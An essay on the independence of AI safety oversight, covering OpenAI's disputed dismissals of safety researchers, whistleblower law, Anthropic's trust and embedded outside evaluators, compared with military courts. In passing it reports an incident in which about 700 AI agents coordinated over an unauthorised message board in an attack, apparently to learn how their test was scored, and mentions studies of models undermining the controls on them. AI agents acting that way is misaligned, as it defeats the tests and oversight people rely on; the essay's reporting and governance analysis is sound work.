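OpenAI has not publicly identified any document, rule or date in connection with the dismissals. An employer has reasonable grounds for not making the details of a dismissal public, since they could embarrass the employee or, if the case involves a leak, spread the secret further, but these grounds don't explain why Korbak would get nothing in writing.

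The company's statements also leave METR's role unclear. Forlini reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR, but Korbak says the only reason he heard involved METR. OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluator, which presumably means that some of it did involve the evaluator. METR declined to comment.

The Signal chats are ambiguous too. People who leak secrets use disappearing messages, but so do many people who just want privacy, and the setting destroys evidence that could clear an innocent sender. Greenblatt was then a researcher at Redwood Research, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had asked Redwood and one other group to examine the Hugging Face attack, so it may have authorised some conversations with Redwood's staff, though it had obviously not authorised everyone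 to discuss everything with them.

Wang's account should be the easiest to check, because mail logs would show whether she opened one message or many, and the IT department would have a record of her request. If her account is accurate, OpenAI dismissed her for an error that its own staff had made possible and that she reported herself. Few people would object to the dismissal if the logs showed that she had visited the mailbox repeatedly.

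Koch points out that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with outside evaluators. The leak inquiry had started weeks before and is enough to explain the date, so the timing proves little, even though it looks bad.

OpenAI had dismissed safety staff over alleged misconduct before. In 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive after she opposed a plan to allow AI erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said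 she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". Any of OpenAI's explanations may be true, but an employee who has watched several critics leave over disputed misconduct will doubt the next one.

On 29 October, Representative Greg Casar and nineteen other House Democrats wrote to Altman, asking what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and requested answers by 13 November. Their letter describes another episode, which Constantin traces to the New York Times. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time. If that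 account is accurate, it is the clearest example yet of OpenAI putting a launch schedule ahead of a specific safety warning.

The lawmakers also want Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Such a promise would change little, because OpenAI already says it does not fire people for raising concerns. The disagreement is over whether it fired these three researchers for doing so.

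### Why a fair dismissal can still silence people

Suppose an OpenAI tester gets an odd result and wants to ask someone at METR whether it matters. She knows that Korbak talked to METR and lost his job, but nobody has told her whether he broke a clear rule or merely annoyed an executive. If he broke a rule, she can protect herself by following it, but if he annoyed an executive, she can protect herself only by avoiding METR. Avoiding METR is therefore the safe choice, since it protects her in both cases.

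She can reason this way without thinking badly of the company. She might put the chance that OpenAI acted fairly at nine in ten. But if it didn't, she would lose her job and perhaps a lot of money in shares for asking the question, while the benefit would go mostly to other people. She may tell herself that a colleague might ask it anyway, and the colleague may be thinking the same about her.

Whether a dismissal deters other employees therefore depends on what they can see, and they see the dismissal but not the evidence for it. The American court in *Boyce* similarly judged the Secretary's conduct by its effect rather than her intent.

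How much the dismissals have discouraged OpenAI's staff is unknown. The main witnesses are the three researchers, who have an interest in making the claim. Similar complaints also predate the dismissals. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research about the risks of advanced AI, and of the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying staff over what they could publish. OpenAI could measure the effect of the dismissals by counting the concerns that staff raise each month, or by having an outsider survey staff anonymously. A drop in the number of concerns after 1 October would be strong evidence that the dismissals had discouraged staff.

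Giving safety staff immunity from dismissal would be a bad solution. Anyone planning to leak would want a job on the safety team, and executives would soon stop telling the team anything. Canada's military judges can be removed, but only after a separate inquiry by other judges.

### How to tell punishment from reprisal

Giving written reasons is the easiest improvement. On the day of the dismissal, the company would give the employee a document stating which rule they allegedly broke, what they did and when. The document could stay confidential. Its main use is to prevent the company from changing its explanation if the first one is discredited. It would also give employees with an honest grievance a specific allegation to answer, and make it much harder for others to call the process vague.

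The decision to dismiss a safety researcher should also belong to someone outside that researcher's reporting line. Korbak says the head of safety told him he was dismissed, though she may only have delivered the message. Neither the manager whose work a researcher has criticised nor the executive waiting for the launch should decide whether that researcher stays. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could make the decision, or appoint someone who reports only to the committee. In the meantime, the company could suspend a suspected leaker on full pay and cut off all access within minutes.

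An independent appeal would do the most to convince outsiders. A retired judge, for example, could read the chats, mail logs and policies under a duty of confidentiality, hear both sides, and publish a page of conclusions without the secrets. The judge would need to do more than check whether the employee broke a rule, because a company that tolerates small breaches by everyone can use a real breach as a pretext to dismiss whomever it likes. If forty other people at OpenAI had access to mailboxes they no longer needed, and some of them had opened a message, the judge would need to find out whether any of them had lost their jobs.

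The *Biagase* test suggests how to divide the burden of proof. An employee would have to show some evidence of a link between the dismissal and safety work. The company, which holds the records, would then have to prove that the safety work played no part in the dismissal. OpenAI might rightly object that no judge can order people to trust each other, so an appeal could award several years' pay instead of the old job. The payment would still make reprisals expensive, and colleagues would learn what had happened from the published finding.

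### The Right to Warn letter and OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI staff had asked for better protection two years earlier. In spring 2024 the company drew criticism for asking departing employees to sign agreements that restricted what they could say about it. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* recounts that Altman had to back away from a policy that threatened to take back stock options from people who did not cooperate. Such a policy can silence critics more effectively than dismissal because it works on people who have already left.

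In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat printed in full. About half signed anonymously. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. The signatories wanted companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to allow open criticism, and to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.

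Their boldest request was that companies not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. This meant tolerating some leaks, on the theory that employers who feared a leak would keep their internal channels working. OpenAI answered that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee. Altman was still helping to lead that committee.

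The following month, whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate OpenAI's earlier non-disclosure agreements, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024).

### What the law protects

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, meets some of these requests. It bars developers of the largest AI models from retaliating against employees who report dangers, and from using contracts or policies that stop them from reporting. The law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and does not cover contractors.

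The act also limits which concerns qualify. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or cause over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A tester's concern that a model could help someone attack a power grid may well qualify, but a concern that the company is rushing a chatbot that flatters lonely people probably does not.

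Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask for a temporary court order and recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps the employee, though the employee must show more at the first step than *Biagase* requires, and the company must prove less at the second.

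The act appears to cover Korbak and Balesni as employees, though Wang's position is less certain. But it does not list private organisations such as METR among the recipients of protected reports. Even if OpenAI dismissed Korbak solely for what he told METR, the act would probably not help him unless he had also reported a qualifying danger inside the company or to the government. Balesni's work on readable reasoning may not qualify either, because arguing for a good policy is not necessarily reporting a specific danger.

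Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, reached a similar view of California law in a comment that Nolan quotes. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety groups, and thought there probably should not be one. He has a point, because a private group owes the company no duty of secrecy unless it has signed something, and almost anyone can start a group and call it a safety group. But OpenAI had invited METR in, and an invited evaluator is of little use if the people who know the most are afraid to answer its questions. A narrower rule could protect what staff tell an evaluator that their employer has engaged, on the subjects it was engaged to study.

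New York and Illinois have passed laws for large AI developers. Both states also have general whistleblower laws, which protect employees who tell a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. European Union law goes further. Its AI Act extends the EU whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, and the directive covers contractors and former staff as well as employees. It also protects some people who go public, for instance when the authorities have failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent. These protections are close to what the Right to Warn signatories wanted, but they offer little to a researcher employed in San Francisco.

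US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025. It would let AI workers complain of retaliation to the Labor Department and then go to court, where they could win their jobs back and receive twice their lost pay. The bill would protect reports to regulators, to Congress and within the company, but not reports to a private evaluator.

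## Anthropic's trust and the outside evaluators inside AI companies

Anthropic has placed people who do not depend on its management both above its executives and among its staff. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects directors. Since October 2026, six employees of METR, the outside group that examined the Hugging Face attack, have worked inside the company. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators. None of these evaluators can stop a release, and the trust can do so in only one situation.

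### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to have five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Only the trust holds Class T shares, a special class that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. Under the original 2023 plan, the number of directors it elects would rise in stages to a majority of the board.

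The trustees pick their own successors. According to Anthropic, the newest trustee is Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. The trustees have put Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, on the board of directors. Anthropic says he has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so at least one director knows an industry where companies need a regulator's approval before they can sell a product.

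OpenAI has no close equivalent to Anthropic's trust, since most of its nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. But trustees who lose confidence in a risk assessment have few suitable ways to respond. They can advise the board and management, and they can replace directors, who can replace the chief executive. Replacing directors and then the chief executive would take far too long in the week before a launch. OpenAI's directors learned in 2023 how hard it is to dismiss a chief executive whom the staff want to keep, and Anthropic's trustees would have to act through the company's directors.

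A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic allowed this because the design was an experiment, and the majority required grows as the trust gains directors. A company should be able to repair an untested structure, but stockholders are most likely to unite against the trust when a safety decision costs them a lot of money, which is when the trust matters most.

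In 2026 Anthropic submitted a confidential draft filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives the company the option to sell shares to the public. If the new shares carry votes, a listing could make a shareholder supermajority harder to assemble, because scattered shareholders seldom act together. Directors would also have to consider that delaying a model may immediately lower the share price.

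### The Responsible Scaling Officer

In October 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer. Someone of that rank can contradict the chief executive without worrying about their next performance rating. But Kaplan was now responsible both for improving the models and for judging whether they were safe enough, and a founder gains more than almost anyone when the company grows.

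The officer and the chief executive make the final decision on a release. They need the approval of the board and the trust only if they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models are risky anyway. This exception is well chosen, because a company under commercial pressure will find that argument especially convincing. But the two executives can approve other releases on their own, whereas OpenAI's safety committee can halt any release.

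Judged by the six questions, the trustees are more independent of Anthropic's executives than the people who do the testing. The executives cannot offer a trustee shares or a promotion, but Anthropic hires the experts who draft the Risk Report, sets their pay and can move them to another project. The trustees cannot rerun a test themselves, so they depend on these experts for information. The two executives can overrule the experts, but it would be hard to do so quietly because the board and the trust receive the staff's criticism along with the report.

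Anthropic's anonymous reporting channel lets staff take complaints about the officer to a director. The chief executive shares in making the officer's decisions, so complaints about the chief executive need an equally safe route. Even with a good channel, staff who complain still work for the company.

### What METR can see and publish at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but has access close to that of the company's own staff. For years, AI companies have let outsiders test their models, and since GPT-4 OpenAI has given some outside testers early versions before release. But someone who receives only a model cannot see how the company trained it or how the staff responded to alarms.

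Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access on 15 October. 春夏冬 (2026), a Japanese journalist, describes the terms in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. The six METR evaluators have company computers, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. The company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks.

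Anthropic withholds customer data, confidential legal advice and the architecture of its models. It argues that architecture seldom matters for assessing risk and that evaluators who also work with rivals might leak it by accident. Staff can approve an exception when architecture does matter. Such exceptions may be necessary, because the article that led to the leak inquiry at OpenAI was about a design that reportedly makes a model's reasoning harder for people to see.

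Anthropic sorts evaluators into three levels. At the lowest level, Anthropic decides what evaluators see and must approve what they publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator at the highest level, which combines access similar to that of staff with the same freedom to publish. Anthropic cannot veto a METR report, but it can require the removal of kinds of information agreed beforehand, and it makes the final decision on whether a passage contains such information. METR may tell readers what access it had and whether it thinks a cut was justified.

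This resembles the Canadian rule that instructions to the chief military prosecutor must generally be made public. Anthropic can still remove an awkward passage, but it has to expect METR to point out the omission.

METR says that it is funded by donations, has never taken money from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept a large amount of free use of the companies' models. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so Anthropic cannot threaten anyone's salary. But METR studies unreleased models, and it would have little to study if the companies stopped inviting it. That puts it in something like the position of a judge on a renewable term.

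Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is weaker on this point, because Anthropic itself pays for the work. The company would prefer a pooled fund or government money, but neither exists yet. It expects both companies to invest at least $1 billion each in this field over five years. With that much money depending on the partnership, Accenture has an obvious reason to keep Anthropic happy.

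Gyges (2026) questioned METR's independence in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written before the terms were public. He argued that METR had too few people for the job and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. That may be right, but the field is small, and people who understand these models well enough to evaluate them will often know the people who build them. METR's published findings are better evidence of how far these ties affect its judgment.

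### OpenAI's shorter pilots

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's plan to give evaluators employee-level access. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the programme appears much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily picked credible partners, but also found that the programme seemed much more restrictive than promised.

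The evaluators have been open about their limits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* warns that its access "is not comparable" to that of an employee. Transluce will review some of the tests OpenAI uses to catch deception and manipulation in its models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a broader project to study whether models try to undermine the mechanisms that keep them under control.

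| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk levels, incidents and how safeguards work | Subversion by models in training, testing and internal use | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| People and time | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk team | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
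| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions of agreed kinds | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| End of the arrangement | Anthropic takes part voluntarily | The pilot ends on schedule | The pilot ends on schedule; both sides intend a broader one in 2027 |

METR has a narrower role at OpenAI than at Anthropic. It plans to study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and to reassess the company's monitoring. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it does little to inform anyone outside the company.

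Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI supplies it with computing power, equipment and a place to work. The people Transluce sends need OpenAI's approval. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. The attack on Hugging Face came mainly from such a model. If Transluce found a similar problem in another one, it could not tell the public, but it could tell the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee. Both arrangements help part-time directors who otherwise depend on management's account of the tests.

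Apollo accepted an unusual restriction on publishing what OpenAI employees tell it. Either OpenAI must formally confirm the information or Apollo must establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say that this limited its conclusions. A company has some reason to worry that one employee's mistaken remark will be published. But asking for confirmation may also show managers which employees spoke to Apollo, and OpenAI had just dismissed METR's technical contact for disputed reasons.

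OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. Short delays make sense when a report describes an exploitable flaw, but they would do more harm if the report came out only after the launch it covered.

In September, before the OpenAI agreements, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. The OpenAI pilots deal with access and, to some extent, resources, but OpenAI has not promised to change a training run or a release because of what the evaluators find.

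### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year before it got staff-like access. In May 2026, it found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI doing AI research (METR, 2026). METR published an updated review along with the original to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. The result is modest, but it means a company was prepared to revise a safety document after an outsider criticised it.

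In August, Anthropic concluded that, as of mid-July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The judgment that attracted most attention came in October, when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate" to rule out misalignment confidently. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, a reason that weakens as models improve, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

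Jurkovic and colleagues also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk, which would make a reassuring result from those methods poor evidence that the risk was low. At least one real incident was of a kind the report had argued was unlikely.

The reviewers had read an unpublished version of the report. Its examples of worrying behaviour, and of how the company's monitoring had responded, led them to think that some risks were higher and the monitoring weaker than the public version suggested. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld passages. Outsiders who had only the public version were therefore likely to be too optimistic, even if every sentence in it was true.

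METR had agreed to this review under older terms that let Anthropic veto it or cut any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions after the company's comments. This is good evidence that Anthropic will tolerate criticism, but it does not show that the company would tolerate a finding that threatened a launch.

Another outside group, SecureBio, agreed with Anthropic about chemical and biological weapons. For its review of the February report, SecureBio received the unedited text and 110 pages of extra material. Anthropic answered more than 70 of its follow-up questions over two months, according to 春夏冬. SecureBio's agreement deserves more confidence than if it had relied on a summary, though Anthropic had a veto here too.

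In November METR published its findings on how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. METR took no payment for the work, which included about fifteen staff interviews and a study of data on test scores, computing and the use of AI.

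METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was a score combining many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up, but described that figure as very uncertain.

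In August Anthropic publicly acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

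The public wording was defensible, but few readers would have guessed that "not yet" meant 1.97. Only someone with access to both versions could have noticed the difference, which is a strong argument for letting outsiders read the private one. The difference also mattered for policy, because Anthropic's safety rules include a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR's work may have had nothing to do with the decision, but investors could now compare both statements.

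Readers could check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, and a sensible worry for anyone who wants AI development to slow down, but withholding the details also protects Anthropic's commercial position.

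For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information, a much broader scope than the agreed categories it had described in October. The work had begun in August, before that announcement. METR used its right to disclose the cuts and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. So Anthropic did not control the conclusion, but readers have to take METR's word for much of it.

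### The Hugging Face inquiry

Members of Congress complained that OpenAI had limited METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt has since moved from Redwood Research to METR. The three found that about 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack, apparently more to learn how their test was scored than to steal the answers. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

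Six days is a short time for three people to understand an incident on that scale. In July, METR had published a list of questions that such investigations should answer, including whether particular training runs had encouraged the misbehaviour. The Decoder reported that METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months.

The complaint is weaker if it means that OpenAI censored the report. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from cuts they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also say the inquiry covered 26 June to 13 July, which is longer than the week Fortune had reported and includes the alert of 27 June. But they studied what the agents did, which could not settle why OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue. A company can keep an inquiry away from its managers by choosing the subject and the number of days it covers, even if it does not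 edit the findings.

### Bank examiners and the Illinois audits

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest American banks. A bank's staff know more about its risks than outsiders do, so regulators place examiners inside who may notice a danger before it harms the public. The same reasoning applies to AI companies, but bank examiners have legal authority.

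An examiner of a national bank may look into all of its affairs and question its officers under oath. Anyone who corruptly obstructs the examination commits a federal crime. If the examiners find something dangerous, the regulator can fine the bank, remove its executives and order it to stop. The bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. METR has none of these powers over Anthropic. It can ask Anthropic for a document and tell the public if Anthropic refuses. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could do little except announce it.

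METR does have one advantage over the examiners, which is that it can publish its findings. American bank examinations are confidential, so customers may not learn what the examiners thought of their bank until it fails. METR's reports can lead customers, investors, employees and legislators to put pressure on a company, but only if some of them read the reports and care.

Legal powers do not guarantee independence either. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs. She said her superiors had pressed her to change a finding that Goldman lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied firing her over the finding, and a court threw out her lawsuit without deciding whose account was true. Goldman had no power to fire her, but she still depended on superiors who had to get along with the company. METR's six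 employees at Anthropic could face the kind of pressure she described from their own managers, who need Anthropic to keep inviting METR.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require such audits. A company that dislikes one audit will not be able to cancel the next, so the audits will be more secure than METR's reviews are now.

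How useful the audits are will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors and what they are allowed to see. Companies choose and pay their own financial auditors, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be agreeable. The AI industry has no common standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Auditors also need criteria for judging a company. If they check only whether a company followed its own safety policy, a company with a weak policy could pass easily.

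## What the military and company cases share, and where the comparison fails

The table applies the six questions to the members of an American court-martial, Canada's military judges, India's Armed Forces Tribunal, and the reviewers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Each question needs two answers for each company, one for the body at the top and one for the staff who assess the models.

| | United States | Canada | India | OpenAI | Anthropic |
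|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them? | The commander, with a slow move towards random selection | The cabinet | The government, from a name that a judge-led committee recommends | The nonprofit's board picks the safety committee; management hires the testers | Trustees pick their successors; management hires the experts |
| Who can remove them? | Members go back to their commander after the trial | The cabinet, for cause, after an inquiry by judges | The government, on grounds that include inefficiency | The board, with no stated grounds; management can move testers | A large stockholder majority can change the trust; management can move experts |
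| Who sets pay and promotion? | Superiors, who may not count court service in ratings | An independent committee reviews pay; superiors have no say | The government | Committee members have careers elsewhere; management pays the testers | Trustees have no financial stake; management pays the experts |
| Who controls information and time? | A judge from outside the local command runs the trial | The chief military judge assigns cases | The chairperson assigns cases; the government supplies staff | Management supplies test results and sets launch dates | Management, though METR sees nearly as much as the risk team |
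| Who can overrule them? | Appeal courts, the highest of them civilian | Civilian appeal judges | The Supreme Court and the High Courts | The board could change the committee's powers; management can overrule testers | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, though the board and trust see staff criticism |
| What follows if someone shows interference? | A retrial or dismissal, if it harmed the accused | A court that lacks independence cannot give a valid verdict, even without proof of pressure | A reasonable fear of bias can void a trial | No stated penalty; California law lets some staff sue over reprisals | Staff can complain anonymously; the same California law applies |

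Both companies have given their strongest protections to the people furthest from the tests. The staff who see a model misbehave are ordinary employees who report to ordinary managers. American military justice had a similar weakness after 1950, when civilian judges sat on the highest military court but commanders still chose the members of trial courts. Canada, by contrast, has protected its military trial judges.

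The changes of 2026 again mostly strengthened oversight at the top of the companies. Kingston, a business ethics professor, reports that directors appointed by Anthropic's trust became a majority of the company's board in April. Anthropic says the trustees choose new trustees "in consultation with" the company, so executives can give their views but apparently cannot block a choice. Christiano will attend OpenAI's board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. These changes do not affect who rates the safety testers' performance.

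### Bans, moved powers and outside review

Armed forces have tried to protect courts-martial by forbidding interference, moving powers out of the chain of command, and letting outsiders review the results.

A ban on pressuring court members leaves the commander's other powers intact, and American officers kept applying pressure after Congress had twice forbidden it. Enforcing the ban also requires a witness, who usually works for the person who broke it. A ban is still worth having, because it is quick to write and gives a nervous subordinate a rule to quote.

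Moving a power to someone protected from pressure works even if nobody complains. The best evidence comes from comparing officers who gave way to pressure with those who did not. Rear Admiral Lorge approved a conviction he doubted, and the general in the Sinclair case turned down a plea offer partly because of the politics. Both were senior, but nothing protected them from the people above them. The military judge in Bergdahl's case spared him prison even though the president had just reminded reporters of his earlier attacks on Bergdahl. Canadian judges with tenure declared part of an order from their most senior officer void, though they were also defending their own position. Protection seems to have mattered more than rank, but these are only a few cases, and nobody has counted how often protected and unprotected officers gave in.

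Taking a power from one office means giving it to another, which may answer to the same superior. American commanders lost some of their power over military courts to military lawyers, but the defence secretary could still dismiss the lawyers' chiefs. Likewise, a company's testers gain little independence by reporting to the head of safety instead of the head of research if one executive supervises both.

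Outside review comes late and can correct only the problems brought to it. Ranjit Thakur had served his whole prison term before India's Supreme Court voided his trial. Outside reviewers also tend to depend on the institutions they review, as India's tribunal does for staff and AI evaluators do for access. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports a complaint from Alex Meinke, head of research at Apollo Research, that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Whichever account is right, OpenAI controls what Apollo can see.

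The military record supports moving powers away from commanders, above all their powers over whoever makes the finding. Doing so also makes the other two remedies, bans and appeals, work better. A protected judge can enforce a ban, as the judge in *Biagase* did, and can leave an honest record for an appeal court.

For a safety board, moving powers away from company leaders mostly means protecting members from removal, which OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) does not do. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, in *How to design an AI ethics board*, propose that removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and that no member should lose a seat over a substantive decision. They also note that a board inside the company learns more, but management can disband it. A contract can make an outside board's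 decisions binding on the company, as with the decisions of Meta's Oversight Board on Facebook and Instagram posts, but an outside board may wait longer for information.

Members of a board without binding powers can still resign. Nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes tasers, resigned after the company announced taser-equipped drones for schools without consulting them. Axon later set up a new board that advises on a limited number of products.

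A red team needs someone other than the head of the launch to hire its members, rate them and decide where they work next, but it does not need a veto. It also needs a minimum number of days with the final version of the model, regardless of the launch schedule. A ban on counting unwelcome findings against people in performance ratings would help testers more than directors, because testers have managers to fear. Outside evaluators could also choose a sample of the tests to repeat, so a tester tempted to soften a result would have to consider that someone else might discover the real one.

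### A rule that makes the release wait

The *Biagase* test could work inside a company. Suppose the tester who found the hospital-network fault, which worked in about four out of ten attempts, rates it "high". Three days before launch, the head of product writes, "Can we live with medium?" By the next morning the rating is "medium", and nobody has logged a new test.

The tester, or a colleague, takes the message and both versions of the report to an examiner who answers to the board's safety committee. The examiner asks whether these facts, if true, would amount to pressure and could have changed this finding. A message followed by an unexplained change is enough to delay the release and require management to explain, but a general feeling that management wants good news would not be.

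Management has three possible answers. It can show that the rating changed before the message arrived, that the message was legitimate (perhaps because the tester had used an outdated severity scale), or that the message made no difference. To show that it made no difference, management can have two testers who have seen neither rating make fifty attempts to reproduce the fault in the final version. If the fault is unchanged, they should succeed about twenty times, and almost certainly between ten and thirty.

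If the new testers make the attack work twenty times and rate the fault "high", that rating stands. Executives may still be able to release the model despite that rating, but they would have to give their reasons. If the attack works only once and the testers choose "medium", the launch goes ahead a few days late.

American military courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt that command influence did no harm. No company could prove a forecast about a new model to that standard, so management should have to prove that the safety review's finding was independent, not that the model is safe. Clear and convincing evidence, the standard California sets for employers accused of reprisals, would probably be enough.

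The delay gives the rule its force, because a manager who pressures a tester just before a launch risks the launch date they want to protect. A tester who dislikes the model could allege pressure to stall it, but the examiner could reject a weak claim the same day. Urgent security fixes would need an exception, with the committee's consent. The rule would be worthless if the chief executive decided which signs were credible. It also doesn't help when no one sends a message and the tester writes "medium" because everyone knows the launch date, so it is no substitute for changing who controls the tester's career.

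### Where a model release differs from a trial

Command influence often comes to light because a defence lawyer, whose client faces prison, has a strong reason to look for it. In a company's safety review, nobody represents the people whom a dangerous model might harm. If a company copied the military's burden of proof without giving someone the job of finding and challenging pressure on reviewers, the rule might never be used.

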